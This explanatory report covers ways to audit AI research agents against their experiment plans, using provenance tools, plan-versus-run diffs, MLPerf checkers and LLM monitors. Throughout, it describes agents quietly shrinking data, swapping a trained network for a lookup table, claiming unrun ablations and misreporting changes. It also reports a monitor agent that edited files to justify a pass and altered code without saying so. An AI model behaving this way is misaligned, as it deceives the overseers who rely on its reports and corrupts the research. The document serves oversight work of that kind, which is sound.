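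Some digests don't cover all the data. When the script logs only a description of a dataset, MLflow computes the digest from the name, source and column structure, so the contents could change without changing the digest. For large evaluation datasets, MLflow hashes only a sample of rows from the beginning and end of the table, according to its source code, so an agent could edit rows in the middle without changing the digest. The script can also supply its own digest, according to MLflow's reference for the dataset functions. If an audit depends on the data, the auditor should therefore compute a separate hash of the whole file.

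#### The code version

Weights & Biases records the current Git commit if the run starts inside a Git repository, but it saves a copy of the code only if the user turns that option on. The Kempner Institute advises researchers to commit their changes before launching a run. Committing matters more with agents, which may edit and rerun a script dozens of times in an afternoon. If the agent doesn't commit each edit, the recorded commit won't match the code that ran. The program that launches the job can prevent this by saving a copy of the code or by refusing to start while changes are uncommitted.

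Rasheed and colleagues write that the records kept by tools such as MLflow show what a system runs, but not why a research claim is correct. They are right that the records don't show why a claim is correct, but the records don't always show what ran, either. If the script wrote the entries itself, they show only what it logged, which may differ from what it did.

### Linking the records with W3C PROV

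Separate records become more useful once an auditor can follow the links between them. W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a vocabulary for these links. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) explains that the vocabulary has three core classes, connected by standard relations: entities are data, activities are processes, and agents are the people or programs responsible for the activities.

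A small PROV graph of run A, in which the loading code cut the data, could look like this when written as a table of links:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Loading (activity) | used | Training file, 50,000 rows (entity) |
| Shortened list, 5,000 rows (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Loading |
| Training (activity) | used | Shortened list |
| Checkpoint (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Training |
| Writing (activity) | used | Configuration file, "50,000" (entity) |
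| Report, "50,000 rows" (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Writing |
| Loading, training, writing | wasAssociatedWith | AI research agent (agent) |

The links point backwards in time, so an auditor starts from a result and follows them to its origins. From the checkpoint, the path leads through training to the list of 5,000 rows. From the report, it leads to the configuration file and bypasses the training run altogether. The graph thus exposes the false number and also explains it: the agent took the figure from the file. (A real graph would have a further link from the writing step to the file of results.)

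PROV standardizes the form of a record but doesn't guarantee that the record is true. A script that writes its own graph could wrongly record 50,000 for the shortened list. Research on scientific workflows distinguishes retrospective provenance, which software records at run time, from prospective provenance, which describes the process in advance (*YesWorkflow*, 2015). The YesWorkflow tool draws its graphs from annotations that the user adds to the script, so the graphs show what the user believes the script does. An auditor could easily mistake such a graph for a record of a run.

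### Reading the script and watching it run

Software can also gather evidence without relying on the script to record it. Static analysis reads the code without executing it, and run-time capture records what the program does as it runs.

#### Static analysis

*Vamsa* (Namaki, Floratou and colleagues, 2020) is a static analyzer that finds which columns of a dataset a Python script uses to train a model. It first turns the script into a graph of variables and operations. It then looks up each operation in a hand-built list of library functions, which lets it label variables as models, training data or features (a model's inputs). Finally, it traces the features back to the columns that the script selected or dropped. In the paper's running example, a script predicts heart disease from patient records, and Vamsa should find that the script leaves out social security numbers.

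Vamsa's average precision and recall ranged from 90.4% to 99.1% on 300 scripts that the researchers labelled by hand, but they chose only scripts for which Vamsa produced an answer. Across the full collection of about 26,000 scripts, it found columns in 81% of the scripts from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and 74% of the notebooks from GitHub. An auditor using it would therefore get no answer for roughly a quarter of scripts.

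A more basic limit of static analysis is that it shows what a program is written to do, which can differ from what happens when it runs. The heart-disease script happens to be an example. As printed, it would crash before training any model, because line 5 converts the table to a plain array and line 6 calls a function that arrays do not have. The columns that Namaki and colleagues give as the correct output are therefore those the script would use if it worked. Reading code also can't show which command-line option someone used. The analysis in *Vamsa* leaves out conditions and loops, whose outcome can depend on the run, and it tracks columns but not rows, so it would miss a dataset cut to a tenth of its length.

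#### Run-time capture

Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, in *noWorkflow* (2017), present a tool that needs only a different launch command. The user types "now run experiment.py" where they would normally type "python experiment.py". The tool then stores three kinds of information:

- the structure of the script, including its functions and their parameters
- the environment, including the operating system and the version of every library
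- the execution, including each function call with its arguments and return value.

noWorkflow also copies the files that the program reads or writes and names each copy by its hash, so identical files are stored only once. In run A, if the main script called a loading function that returned 5,000 rows, the shortened list would appear in the record as that function's return value. By default, noWorkflow follows execution only in the main script, so the record wouldn't show the cut if a function in another file both loaded the data and trained the model. It also doesn't capture network or database access directly, although it records the functions that the script called to gain that access.

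ReproZip, first published in 2013, works at a lower level. It traces a program's requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file, and packs the files so that someone else can repeat the run on another machine. Pimentel and colleagues observe that tracking at this level works for any programming language and needs nothing from the user, but its output is hard to relate to the meaning of the experiment. For run A, the trace would show that the program opened the right training file, but not that it then discarded nine rows in ten.

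Later research tools record more detail. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) tracks changes to individual values in a table as a script transforms it, which should let an auditor find the step where rows disappeared. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) records single arithmetic operations, because noWorkflow treats a function call as one step even if it performs thousands of them. That much detail would be useless for auditing a training run, since training a language model of 100 million parameters on 15 million words takes roughly 10 quadrillion operations.

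Machine-learning teams now mostly use trackers, while reproducibility specialists are still the main users of tools like noWorkflow and ReproZip. These older tools are worth reconsidering because they collect evidence from a script even if its author did nothing to record it, which may well be the case with an agent's script.

### Recording the agent as well as the experiment

Newer systems also record what the agent did between runs. Souza and colleagues extended PROV with classes for AI agents, the tools they use, and each call to a language model, including the prompt, the response, and settings such as the model's name and temperature. They implemented this in Flowcept, an open-source provenance system that can also take in data from MLflow. When a programmer places a one-line tag above a function, Flowcept records the function's inputs and outputs each time it runs. It can also record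 which machine and processor the function ran on and how heavily the function used them.

This method captures values at the boundary of the function. If the script cuts the list from 50,000 rows to 5,000 before it calls a tagged training function, the record shows 5,000, but if the function itself makes the cut, the record shows 50,000. The tags therefore belong on small functions close to the model.

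Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow for 3D-printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model chooses the control settings for each layer. They call the evaluation preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The evaluation shows that an auditor can trace a decision back to its prompt and data, but it provides little evidence of how well the system would work with an agent that rewrites its own training code, partly because the first implementation recorded only the agent's name and identifier, not the version of its tools' code.

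Linking an agent's decisions to its runs would help an auditor investigate deviations from the plan. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, argues that when a model's output affects an experiment, the record should contain the model's version, its exact input, the rule for turning its output into a decision, and the resulting action. Suppose a run fails for lack of memory, and the next one succeeds after the agent cuts the number of examples per update to 16. The two configurations show that the setting changed. The linked record would also show the error message in the agent's input and its decision to cut the number, so it would be hard to claim that nobody knew of the change. The agent's stated reason may not be the real one, since a language model can generate a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

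### What the evidence costs

The methods differ in storage, in how much they slow the run, and in how much work they need:

| Method | Storage | Slowdown | Work for the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual tracker entries | Small | Slight | Code for every value |
| Automatic tracker entries | Small, unless it saves the model | Slight | One line, with a supported library |
| Static analysis (Vamsa) | One graph per script | None during the run | None per script, but someone must maintain the list of library functions |
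| Run-time capture (noWorkflow) | Copies of all files, plus a record that grows with loops | Grows with the number of function calls | A different launch command |
| Tagged functions (Flowcept) | Inputs and outputs of each tagged call | Grows with the number of tagged calls | A tag on every function of interest |
| Checkpoint with Adam's state | Three times the weights alone | Time to write the file | A line or two |

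Static analysis is very fast. Namaki and colleagues measured an average of 0.9 seconds and a maximum of 3.9 for scripts of 600 to 900 lines. Storage is the main problem for noWorkflow, since a training loop can call the same functions millions of times. Pimentel and colleagues suggest limiting how deep into nested calls the tool looks, or moving heavy computation into separate files that it ignores by default. Both remedies leave out the part of the program that an auditor of machine-learning runs most wants to see. Pimentel and colleagues give no figures for how much noWorkflow slows a program down.

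Tagging can be tedious for people. In *Facilitating the sharing of electrophysiology data analysis results through in-depth provenance capture* (2023), the researchers had to wrap at least eight library functions and tag at least seven of their own to use a tool called Alpaca in one analysis of brain recordings. An agent could make these edits in seconds, so the labor matters less now. But if the agent chooses which functions to tag, it also controls what the auditor can see.

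The researcher should therefore write the recording code once, outside the agent's project, and have the launch program attach it to whatever script the agent produces. The recording code should send its output somewhere the agent cannot edit, and it does not have to capture everything. Hashing a 100-gigabyte dataset takes under two minutes on a disk that reads a gigabyte per second, and storing a 32-byte hash for each distinct row in the invented experiment takes 1.6 megabytes. For a model of 100 million parameters stored at 4 bytes each, a final checkpoint with Adam's state takes about 1.2 gigabytes.

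## How does a field-by-field comparison work, and what does it catch?

With a contract on one side and a record of the run on the other, a short program can do the comparison. Programmers call the result a diff, a list of the places where two records differ. Much of the procedure prepares the records, since the plan and the log rarely use the same names and units:

```
compare(plan, run, report):
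    P = resolve(plan)        # fill in defaults, apply approved amendments
    R = resolve(run)         # prefer observed values to declared ones
    normalise P and R        # one name and one unit per field
    add derived quantities   # epochs, effective batch, compute
    for each field f in P or R:
        if f is not in R:                           missing
        else if f is not in P:                      extra
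        else if R[f] is within tolerance of P[f]:   match
        else:                                       mismatch
    for each mismatch, search the report:
        disclosed, omitted or contradicted
```

Take an invented plan to train a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on 50,000 examples for 10,000 steps. A step is one update of the weights. The effective batch, meaning the number of examples that contribute to each update, is 256. The agent instead used 12,500 examples, a model with 410 million parameters and 2,400 steps, at the same effective batch. The program might return this:

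| Field | Plan | Run | Run as share of plan | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 50,000 | 12,500 | 25% | exact | mismatch |
| Parameters | 1.4 billion | 410 million | 29% | rounding only | mismatch |
| Steps | 10,000 | 2,400 | 24% | exact | mismatch |
| Effective batch | 256 | 256 | 100% | exact | match |
| Epochs (derived) | 51.2 | 49.2 | 96% | 5% | match |
| Hash of training file | in contract | no entry | | exact | missing |
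| "max_samples" | no entry | 12,500 | | | extra |

The missing hash counts as "uncertain" under Chen and colleagues' rule. The extra field helps most in finding the cause, because a setting called "max_samples" probably reduced the amount of data. A program that checked only the fields in the plan would miss it.

In the last step, the program checks whether the report discloses each change. Suppose the agent wrote, "We trained for about 50 epochs with an effective batch size of 256." Both numbers are accurate, but the sentence discloses none of the three changes, so the program marks all three as omitted. If the report also gave the model's size as 1.4 billion parameters, the program would mark that mismatch as contradicted, which is worse. A text search can find "12,500" in a report, but interpreting a phrase such as "a quarter of the data" requires a language model or a person.

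### False alarms from exact matching

A program that compared the two files as they stand would report many differences that don't matter and could miss some that do. Renamed settings are a common cause. AMD's *Megatron backend configuration reference*, which documents software for training large language models, marks the setting "batch_size" as deprecated in favor of "micro_batch_size" and "global_batch_size". If a contract used the old name and the run used the new ones, an exact comparison would report one missing field and two extra ones.

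A table of equivalent names solves this, but someone has to write it carefully. The old "batch_size", for example, could correspond to either "train_batch_size" or "eval_batch_size", which mean different things. Approximate text matching is a poor substitute because it can confuse these similar names. It also misses some equivalent names. ABE-Ralph matches the names of datasets and methods approximately, yet Yu and colleagues still had a run fail because of a mismatch between "acc" and "accuracy".

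Defaults can hide real differences between a plan and a run, and filling them in can add irrelevant ones. In AMD's reference, the effective batch size defaults to 128 in the base settings file and to 16 in a second file that overrides it. If the plan relied on the first file and the run on the second, neither configuration would mention the batch size, and a text comparison would find nothing. Resolving both records first, so that they include the defaults, exposes the difference. But if a new version of a library adds twenty settings, all switched off, the run's resolved record gains twenty fields even though the experiment is unchanged. The checker can ignore an extra field if its value is known to have no effect, but it shouldn't ignore extra fields in general, as "max_samples" shows.

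The comparison also has to account for units. Some training loops count a step each time they process a small group of examples, and others count only updates to the weights. If the plan calls for 10,000 updates and the code adds up the gradients from four groups before each one, a correct run appears in the first kind of log as 40,000 steps, and a naive comparison would wrongly flag it. It would make a more serious error if that log showed 10,000 steps, because it would report a match when the run had made only 2,500 updates.

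Even the number of parameters is ambiguous. A model described as having 1.4 billion parameters might have 1.41 billion in total and 1.21 billion without its embedding table, which converts words into numbers. Two tools that both count correctly could therefore report totals that differ by 14%, so the contract should specify which count to use.

### Quantities calculated from several fields

The number of epochs in the worked example comes from three other fields:

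epochs = steps × effective batch ÷ training examples

The plan specifies 10,000 × 256 ÷ 50,000 = 51.2 epochs (steps × batch size ÷ dataset size), and the run completed 2,400 × 256 ÷ 12,500 = 49.2. The difference is 4%, so an auditor who checked only epochs, with a tolerance of 5%, would pass the run. Yet the model processed only 614,400 examples (counting repeats), which is 24% of the planned 2,560,000.

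A tighter tolerance wouldn't fix the check, because the agent cut the steps and the data by nearly the same factor, which cancels in the division. With 2,500 steps, the run would have had exactly 51.2 epochs. This can easily happen without any intent to hide the cut. Many scripts take the number of epochs as a setting and calculate the steps from the dataset's size, so shrinking the dataset automatically reduces the steps and leaves the number of epochs unchanged. Any ratio has this weakness, so a contract that specifies epochs should also specify the number of examples or steps.

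#### Effective batch

Other derived quantities prevent false alarms. For ordinary training on several devices:

effective batch = micro-batch × accumulation × devices

The micro-batch is the number of examples that one device processes at once, and accumulation is the number of micro-batches it processes per update. A plan might reach a batch size of 256 with a micro-batch of 8, accumulation of 4 and 8 devices (8 × 4 × 8). An agent with only two graphics cards, and less memory on each, could use 4 × 32 × 2. All three settings differ from the plan, but the product is still 256, so the change is harmless for most networks. Even so, MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide from an industry group that runs machine-learning benchmarks, requires developers of reference code to verify by experiment that accumulation closely emulates training with a large batch.

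The same formula catches a deviation that comparing the settings one by one would miss. If the agent moves the job from eight devices to one without changing the configuration file, the micro-batch is still 8 and the accumulation still 4, but the effective batch has dropped to 32. Huawei's *Model Hyperparameters*, a guide for people who move training code to the company's processors, lists miscalculating the effective batch from the single-device batch as a common problem. The check should therefore take the number of devices from the hardware record.

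"Devices" is a simplification, because large models often need several cards to process one example together, and the formula should count each such group once. If 72 cards work in groups of eight with a micro-batch of 1 and no accumulation, the effective batch is 9. An auditor who multiplied by 72 would wrongly report a mismatch.

The batch size can also change during a run. AMD's reference includes a setting that increases it on a schedule and another, off by default, that AMD says lets it shrink if memory is insufficient. With either in use, multiplying steps by batch size no longer gives the number of examples processed, so the program has to add up the logged batch sizes.

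#### Training compute

A common approximation for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the model reads. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training code calculates the gradients. At 512 tokens an example, the two versions of the worked example compare as follows:

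| | Plan | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Examples processed | 2,560,000 | 614,400 |
| Tokens | 1.31 billion | 315 million |
| Parameters | 1.4 billion | 410 million |
| Operations | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ |

The run used about one fourteenth of the planned compute. The comparison had already found the smaller model and the missing steps, but the compute check is useful when the log is wrong, for instance because the script wrote the planned values into the tracker. The check needs only the plan and the scheduler's record of the job, which the script cannot alter. Four graphics cards that each sustain 100 trillion operations per second would need about 7.6 hours for the planned experiment and 32 minutes for the one that ran.

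The estimate is rough because a small model may use a card less efficiently than a large one, examples shorter than 512 tokens need less work, and evaluation and saving also take time. A checker should therefore raise an alarm only if the run time is too short by a factor of two or more. That threshold easily catches a fourteenfold cut in training, but it would miss an agent that dropped a fifth of the training.

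The formula also needs the number of parameters used for each token, which in some recent models is only a small part of the total. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token (MLCommons, 2026). An auditor who used the total would overestimate the planned compute about eighteenfold, and a run that followed the plan would appear to deviate from it greatly.

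### How MLPerf checks its entrants

MLCommons has long used automatic checks of this kind in its MLPerf Training benchmark. The benchmark measures how fast a system can train a range of models to a target accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). In its "closed" division, competing companies all train the same model under the same rules, so their times can be used to compare hardware and software. They have a motive to do less than the full experiment, because that would improve their time. An agent facing a time limit is under similar pressure.

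Every entry has to pass the package checker described in MLCommons' *MLPerf Logging*. It runs a compliance checker on the training log, a convergence checker on the results, and a third program on the hardware description. The two cases below come from the v5.1 round. The latest round, v6.1, came out a year later, in November 2026, so individual limits may have changed.

#### The compliance checker

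The compliance checker reads lines that the training code writes to a log. Each line has the name of a setting or event, its value, the time, and the file and line number of the code that wrote it, so a reviewer who doubts a value can find the code that logged it.

The rules are in separate files, one for all entries, one for the closed division, and one for the specific benchmark. A laboratory could organize its contracts the same way, with general rules for all experiments and a short file for each new experiment.

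MLCommons requires each benchmark to list the settings that entrants may tune, with a rule for each, such as "any positive integer" or a grid of allowed values. In AMD's account of its v5.1 entry, the benchmark built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B had only three tunable settings: the batch size, the learning rate (which controls the size of each weight update), and the number of examples over which the learning rate warms up. The reference code must set all non-tunable command-line settings correctly by default, which prevents some accidental deviations before any checker runs.

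Some rules are formulas. Hong, in *llama 3.1 405b compliance checker issue*, reports one from an entry by the University of Florida. The learning rate in this benchmark first rises over a number of warm-up steps and then falls over a number of decay steps. The rule for the second number was:

decay steps = ⌈1,200,000 × 1,152 ÷ batch size⌉ − warm-up steps

The brackets mean "round up". With a batch of 1,152, the two phases together last 1.2 million steps. The formula adjusts this total for other batch sizes so that the schedule always covers about the same number of examples. Hong's team used a batch of 1,008 and 9,143 warm-up steps, so the correct value was 1,362,286. Their log had 1,362,287, so the checker failed the run.

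An error of one step in 1.36 million has no plausible effect on training. Hong writes that the training was fine and asks whether the logging arithmetic is at fault. Rounding is a likely cause, since the total of 1,371,429 minus 9,142 gives exactly the logged value. The script may have rounded the warm-up down in one place and up in another. The formula is a good rule because it lets entrants choose their batch size without letting them freely choose their schedule. But its tolerance is too strict, because it requires an exact match on the result of a division that leaves a remainder.

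The same log lacked a required record that the machine had cleared its cache, but the checker issued only a warning.

Most of the values the log checker reads are only declarations, though, because the entrant's own script writes the log. MLCommons has other defenses. The reference code comes with a script that verifies the prepared dataset, usually by its hash, and the submission rules include requirements for source code and a review of entries. MLCommons also sometimes modifies or invalidates results after publication, according to its *Benchmark Suite Results*. An audit that borrowed only the log checker would lack these protections.

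#### The convergence checker

The convergence checker compares how much training an entry needed to reach the target accuracy with how much the reference runs needed. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* describes the check as a way to avoid entries that converge faster than the reference. Converging too fast suggests that something about the experiment was different, even if every logged setting was correct. An entry that converges slowly still passes, since this only worsens the entrant's own time.

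psyhtest, in *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, posted the output for one failed entry (RCPs are "reference convergence points"). Twenty reference runs with a batch of 32 had needed 215,040 training examples on average. From their spread, the checker set a minimum of 206,333. The entry averaged 180,576, or 16% less than the reference, and failed.

The output labels all these figures "epochs", but they are epochs for some benchmarks and examples for others. The 215,040 for the 8-billion-parameter model, for instance, is too large to be a number of passes through a dataset. A table in MLCommons' guide also puts both units in one column, with 0.79 for a graph network and 2,552,704 for BERT. This is harmless while the checker compares each benchmark only with itself, but a program that merged records from different benchmarks would have to reconcile the units first.

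The comparison also has to use the right batch size. In the reference runs for Llama 3.1 8B, reaching the target took about 162,000 examples with a batch size of 16 and 346,000 with a batch size of 128. An agent that raised the batch size from 16 to 128 but kept the planned number of examples would probably stop well short of the expected accuracy.

It isn't clear that psyhtest had done anything wrong. The issue describes fast convergence as a general finding that the working group had already discussed, and it proposes two remedies. Entrants could slow their training by lengthening the warm-up and adjusting the learning rate, or NVIDIA could supply new reference points within days. The first remedy would have entrants make their training worse to pass a check. The second is more sensible if the old reference runs were badly tuned, but it lets a competitor replace the standard after an entry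 has failed it.

For an agent's experiment, the equivalent warning sign is a result that is too good for the amount of training. Checking for this requires reference runs, which are hard to get. MLCommons asks for at least twice as many reference runs as an entry needs, at each of three or more batch sizes, so a benchmark that requires ten runs per entry needs at least 60 reference runs. A new method has none, but an auditor could still apply the check to the baseline if other people have trained it often enough.

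### Setting tolerances

Hong's case shows the cost of having no tolerance, and the epoch check in the worked example shows how a deviation can slip through with one. A single percentage for every field is a bad compromise because fields vary for different reasons:

| Kind of value | Example | Reasonable tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the plan | Training examples, file hashes | none |
| Result of a division | Decay steps | 1 |
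| Rounded in the plan | "1.4 billion parameters" | 1.35 to 1.45 billion |
| Different in every run | Examples needed to reach a target | from the spread of repeated runs |
| Rough estimate | Compute inferred from run time | a factor of two |

Only the last two kinds of field need a wide tolerance. If the contract calls for 50,000 examples, a faithful run should read all 50,000, so a 5% tolerance on that field would only let an agent drop 2,500 of them. An agent with a good reason to drop some can request an amendment.

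For values that differ between runs, a checker's tolerance has to be based on measured variation. In MLCommons' table, the standard deviation of the amount of training needed ranges from zero to 10% of the average, depending on the benchmark and batch size. For RetinaNet, a network that detects objects in images, it is 9% with a batch size of 320 but zero with a batch size of 256, where every reference run needed exactly four epochs. The zero is probably a result of testing accuracy only at the end of each epoch, which hides smaller differences. A checker that used zero as its tolerance would reject any run that needed a fifth epoch.

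The twenty reference runs in psyhtest's output show how a tolerance trades false alarms for misses. Suppose a shortcut let every one of them reach the target with 10% fewer examples, and a checker judged each run on its own:

| Minimum allowed | Faithful runs that fail | Runs with the shortcut that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 206,333 examples | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 190,000 examples | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

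Lowering the limit removes the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. No limit keeps both low, because some faithful runs learn as fast as some runs with the shortcut.

MLPerf largely avoids the problem by averaging several runs. The guide lists ten for this benchmark, and their average varies only about a third as much as a single run. At the limit of 206,333, roughly one faithful entry in a hundred would then fail by chance, or somewhat more allowing for error in the reference average. An entry with the 10% shortcut would almost never pass. The entry that psyhtest describes was about nine standard errors below the reference average, too far to be explained by chance, so either the experiment or the reference was wrong. If an agent runs each experiment only once, its auditor has no average to check, which is a good reason for a contract to require repeated runs of at least the main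 comparison.

Small tolerances also compound. If a contract allows 5% on parameters, steps and effective batch, an agent can reduce each by 5% and use 14% less compute without causing a mismatch. A separate limit on the product of the three, calculated from the logged values, catches this. The limit has to be tighter than the factor of two suitable for run times, which is possible because the logged values are exact.

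## How do language-model monitors check methods that no setting records?

Suppose a contract calls for a neural network that sorts customer messages by topic. The agent trains the network exactly as planned, saves it, and then measures accuracy with this code:

```
model = load("classifier.pt")
table = {"refund": "billing", "password": "account", "parcel": "delivery"}

def classify(message):
    for word in message.split():
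        if word in table:
            return table[word]
    return "other"
```

The code loads the network but never uses it, and does all the sorting with a table of three words instead. Every field in the contract still matches, because the agent read 50,000 rows from the right file, made 2,346 updates and saved a checkpoint with the right number of parameters. The log of opened files also shows that the evaluation script opened that checkpoint. The accuracy in the report was actually measured, but it is the accuracy of the table.

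The example is invented, but Yu and colleagues give two accounts of ABE-Ralph's RAG run, and in one of them the agent made a similar substitution. A planner who foresaw this could add a field that counts calls to the network. But nobody can foresee every substitution or bug, and checking for the rest requires reading the code. An LLM monitor is a large language model that reads the code and judges whether the plan, code, logs and report agree.

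### From a report to a list of verdicts

A monitor should first split the report into claims small enough to check one at a time. It should split the plan the same way, because the report may leave out a planned step, and a list drawn only from the report would not include that step.

For each claim, the monitor retrieves the relevant code and log lines. Searching for matching words is risky. In the example, a search for "classifier" would find the training script, which follows the plan. It is safer to trace the number in the report back through the results file, the script that wrote the file and the functions the script called, which in the example leads to the table.

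The monitor then gives each claim one of three verdicts:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trained the network for three epochs on 50,000 messages | The optimizer counted 2,346 updates, and the loop counted 50,000 distinct rows | supported |
| The trained network sorts the test messages | "classify" returns values from a table and never calls the network | contradicted |
| The agent chose the learning rate on separate validation data | No log of any such comparison | unverifiable |

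Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, give these verdicts a more exact form. They ask whether up to three relations hold for each claim:

- **Evidence to idea:** the cited source contains the finding, under the conditions stated, and the agent's own inferences are distinguishable from what the source found.
- **Idea to implementation:** the design that gets credit for a result is the design that the code implemented and ran.
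- **Experiment to claim:** the completed experiments support the claim's scope and certainty.

A claim has "drifted" if any relation it needs is definitely broken. If none is definitely broken but the records don't show whether all of them hold, the claim is unverifiable. A documented change of design doesn't count as drift if the agent updated its claims to match. In one run of AI Scientist-v2, a later version of Sakana's system, the idea was a plug-in for an existing model, but the code implemented a replacement for that model. This breaks the relation between idea and implementation, as the lookup table does.

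The unverifiable verdict matters a great deal in practice. Wang and colleagues audited their own research system, Xcientist, and three others on three research tasks. For the other three systems together, 86 of 114 claims about implementation were unverifiable and only two were confirmed mismatches. For Xcientist, seven of 122 were unverifiable and one was a mismatch. Wang and colleagues' headline measure adds the two kinds together:

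claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) ÷ all claims

Xcientist does far better on that measure, but the paper acknowledges that most of the difference comes from unverifiable records. There are too few confirmed mismatches to show that its code is more faithful. The audit also had a fixed budget, and a longer search might have settled some of the open claims.

#### Evidence for each verdict

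A monitor should cite the file and line behind each verdict. An ordinary program can then confirm that the quoted line exists, which guards against invented evidence but not misreading. The program can also compare the monitor's account of what it read with the list of files it opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) applies this second check to agents' reviews of software. In one security audit, the transcript showed that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened all 100 files and read every line, so its account of the scope was accurate. It also found all four planted defects.

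#### Combining repeated judgements

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor may run the monitor several times. The rule for combining the answers matters. Suppose a single run flags 70% of real deviations and 10% of faithful claims, and the runs err independently:

| Rule | Deviations flagged | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 10% |
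| Flag if any of three runs does | 97% | 27% |
| Flag if at least two of three do | 78% | 3% |

Errors in real runs of one model aren't independent, so repetition helps less than the table suggests. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) ran their monitor three times on every project and found that it tended to award a pass by exploiting ambiguities in its instructions. Repeating the run does little to correct a bias that every run shares. A second model from another developer may help more, although it could have the same bias.

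### One long prompt or an agent with tools

The simplest monitor is a model given the plan, code, logs and report in a single prompt. This takes only one call to the model, and the auditor knows exactly what text the model received. It is adequate for a short script. A longer project may not fit in the prompt, and even if it does, the monitor may overlook material in the middle, as research agents also can.

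Some comparisons use only text. RegCheck, for example, compares the registrations of human studies with the resulting papers. The equivalent for an AI agent's run is comparing the plan with the report, which is the weakest of the six comparisons.

A monitor that is itself an agent can open files as it needs them, follow a call from one file to another, and run code. In the lookup-table case, it could replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the evaluation. If the accuracy stayed the same, the network had contributed nothing. This test would work even if the agent being checked had hidden the table in code that no reader could follow.

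But a monitoring agent can overlook a file it never opens, and it can tamper with the evidence. In early runs, Bai and colleagues' monitor sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade edits. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this, and the researchers also restricted the monitor's file access and tracked changes with version control. Even so, when told to copy code and run it exactly, the monitor occasionally altered the copy without saying so. The auditor should therefore give the monitor a copy of the project, keep the original out of its reach, and compare the code it ran with the original.

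### MechEvalAgent

Bai and colleagues' monitor, MechEvalAgent, is a set of specialized agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team tested it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's behavior by its internal parts. Ten were replications by an AI agent, ten were an agent's studies of open questions, and ten were published human work.

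MechEvalAgent receives the plan as well as the code, a walkthrough of the code and the report. Bai and colleagues include the plan partly to catch cases where an agent quietly replaces the intended method with one that gives better results. The monitor fills in a checklist of pass-or-fail items in three groups:

- **Coherence** covers whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code implements every step of the plan, and whether the agent followed its instructions.
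- **Reproducibility** covers whether the code runs and computes what the text describes. One agent repeats the experiment from the plan and the code without seeing the report, and another checks that the new numbers are within 5% of the old ones.
- **Generalizability** covers whether the finding holds for another model or new data, which has little to do with fidelity to the plan.

Hiding the report from the agent that repeats the experiment is a good idea because it prevents the agent from copying the expected answer. The item on the plan refers to the plan's "final version", so an agent that rewrote its plan after the experiment would pass. The auditor should supply the locked version instead. For the ten human projects, the researchers extracted the plan from the published paper, so the item actually compares the report with the code.

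#### What it found

The item on the plan had a failure rate of 23.3%. The clearest case of an undisclosed change came from a study of how a model predicts acronyms. The report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence that the agent had found the right parts of the network, but it did not mention that the code had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment on the full dataset and got 0.72, so the shortcut had made the result look worse. The human reviewer found no problem. A contract field for the number of evaluation examples would also have caught the change.

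Other findings did require reading the paper and the code. In a study by human researchers on erasing concepts from language models, the paper reported an analysis of the model's internal activations and a test against attacks, but the repository had no code for either. The two experiments therefore can't be verified, though the researchers may have run them without publishing the scripts. In *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier account of the project, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) describe a worse case, in which an AI agent claimed to have run ablation studies but its code showed that it had not.

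The monitor can also find the reason for a change that looks arbitrary. In a study of how models represent uncertainty, a human reviewer criticized the agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only if the first one failed to load. If the plan named the first model, the switch is still a deviation, but the reader knows its cause.

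Human reviewers caught errors that the monitor missed. One agent reported that a neuron had a support value of +0.13 across a multilingual task. A reviewer noticed that this value came from the translation part alone and was not an average over the whole task.

#### How far it agreed with people

MechEvalAgent's verdicts matched the human reviewers' on 86.4% of items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. The reviewers recorded 87 failures in roughly 600 judgements (about 20 checklist items for each of 30 projects). If each failure is one item, a monitor that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers about 85% of the time, so the agreement rates are weaker evidence of MechEvalAgent's accuracy than they appear.

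The counts of failures are more useful. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that people had found (77%) and reported 51 that they had not. Some of the 51 are clearly real, like the 20-example shortcut. Others are disagreements about the checklist. For example, the monitor marked repeated blocks of code as redundant where people did not, and agreement on that item was only 30% to 40%. Only one person reviewed each project, and all the reviewers were authors of the paper, so nobody independent established which of the 51 were real. The appendix gives an average of about 4.6 extra issues per project, which would make about 137 in total.

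The 51 additional failures also depend on how MechEvalAgent's three runs were combined, because it failed an item if any run failed it. With a majority vote, overall agreement rose to 89.4%.

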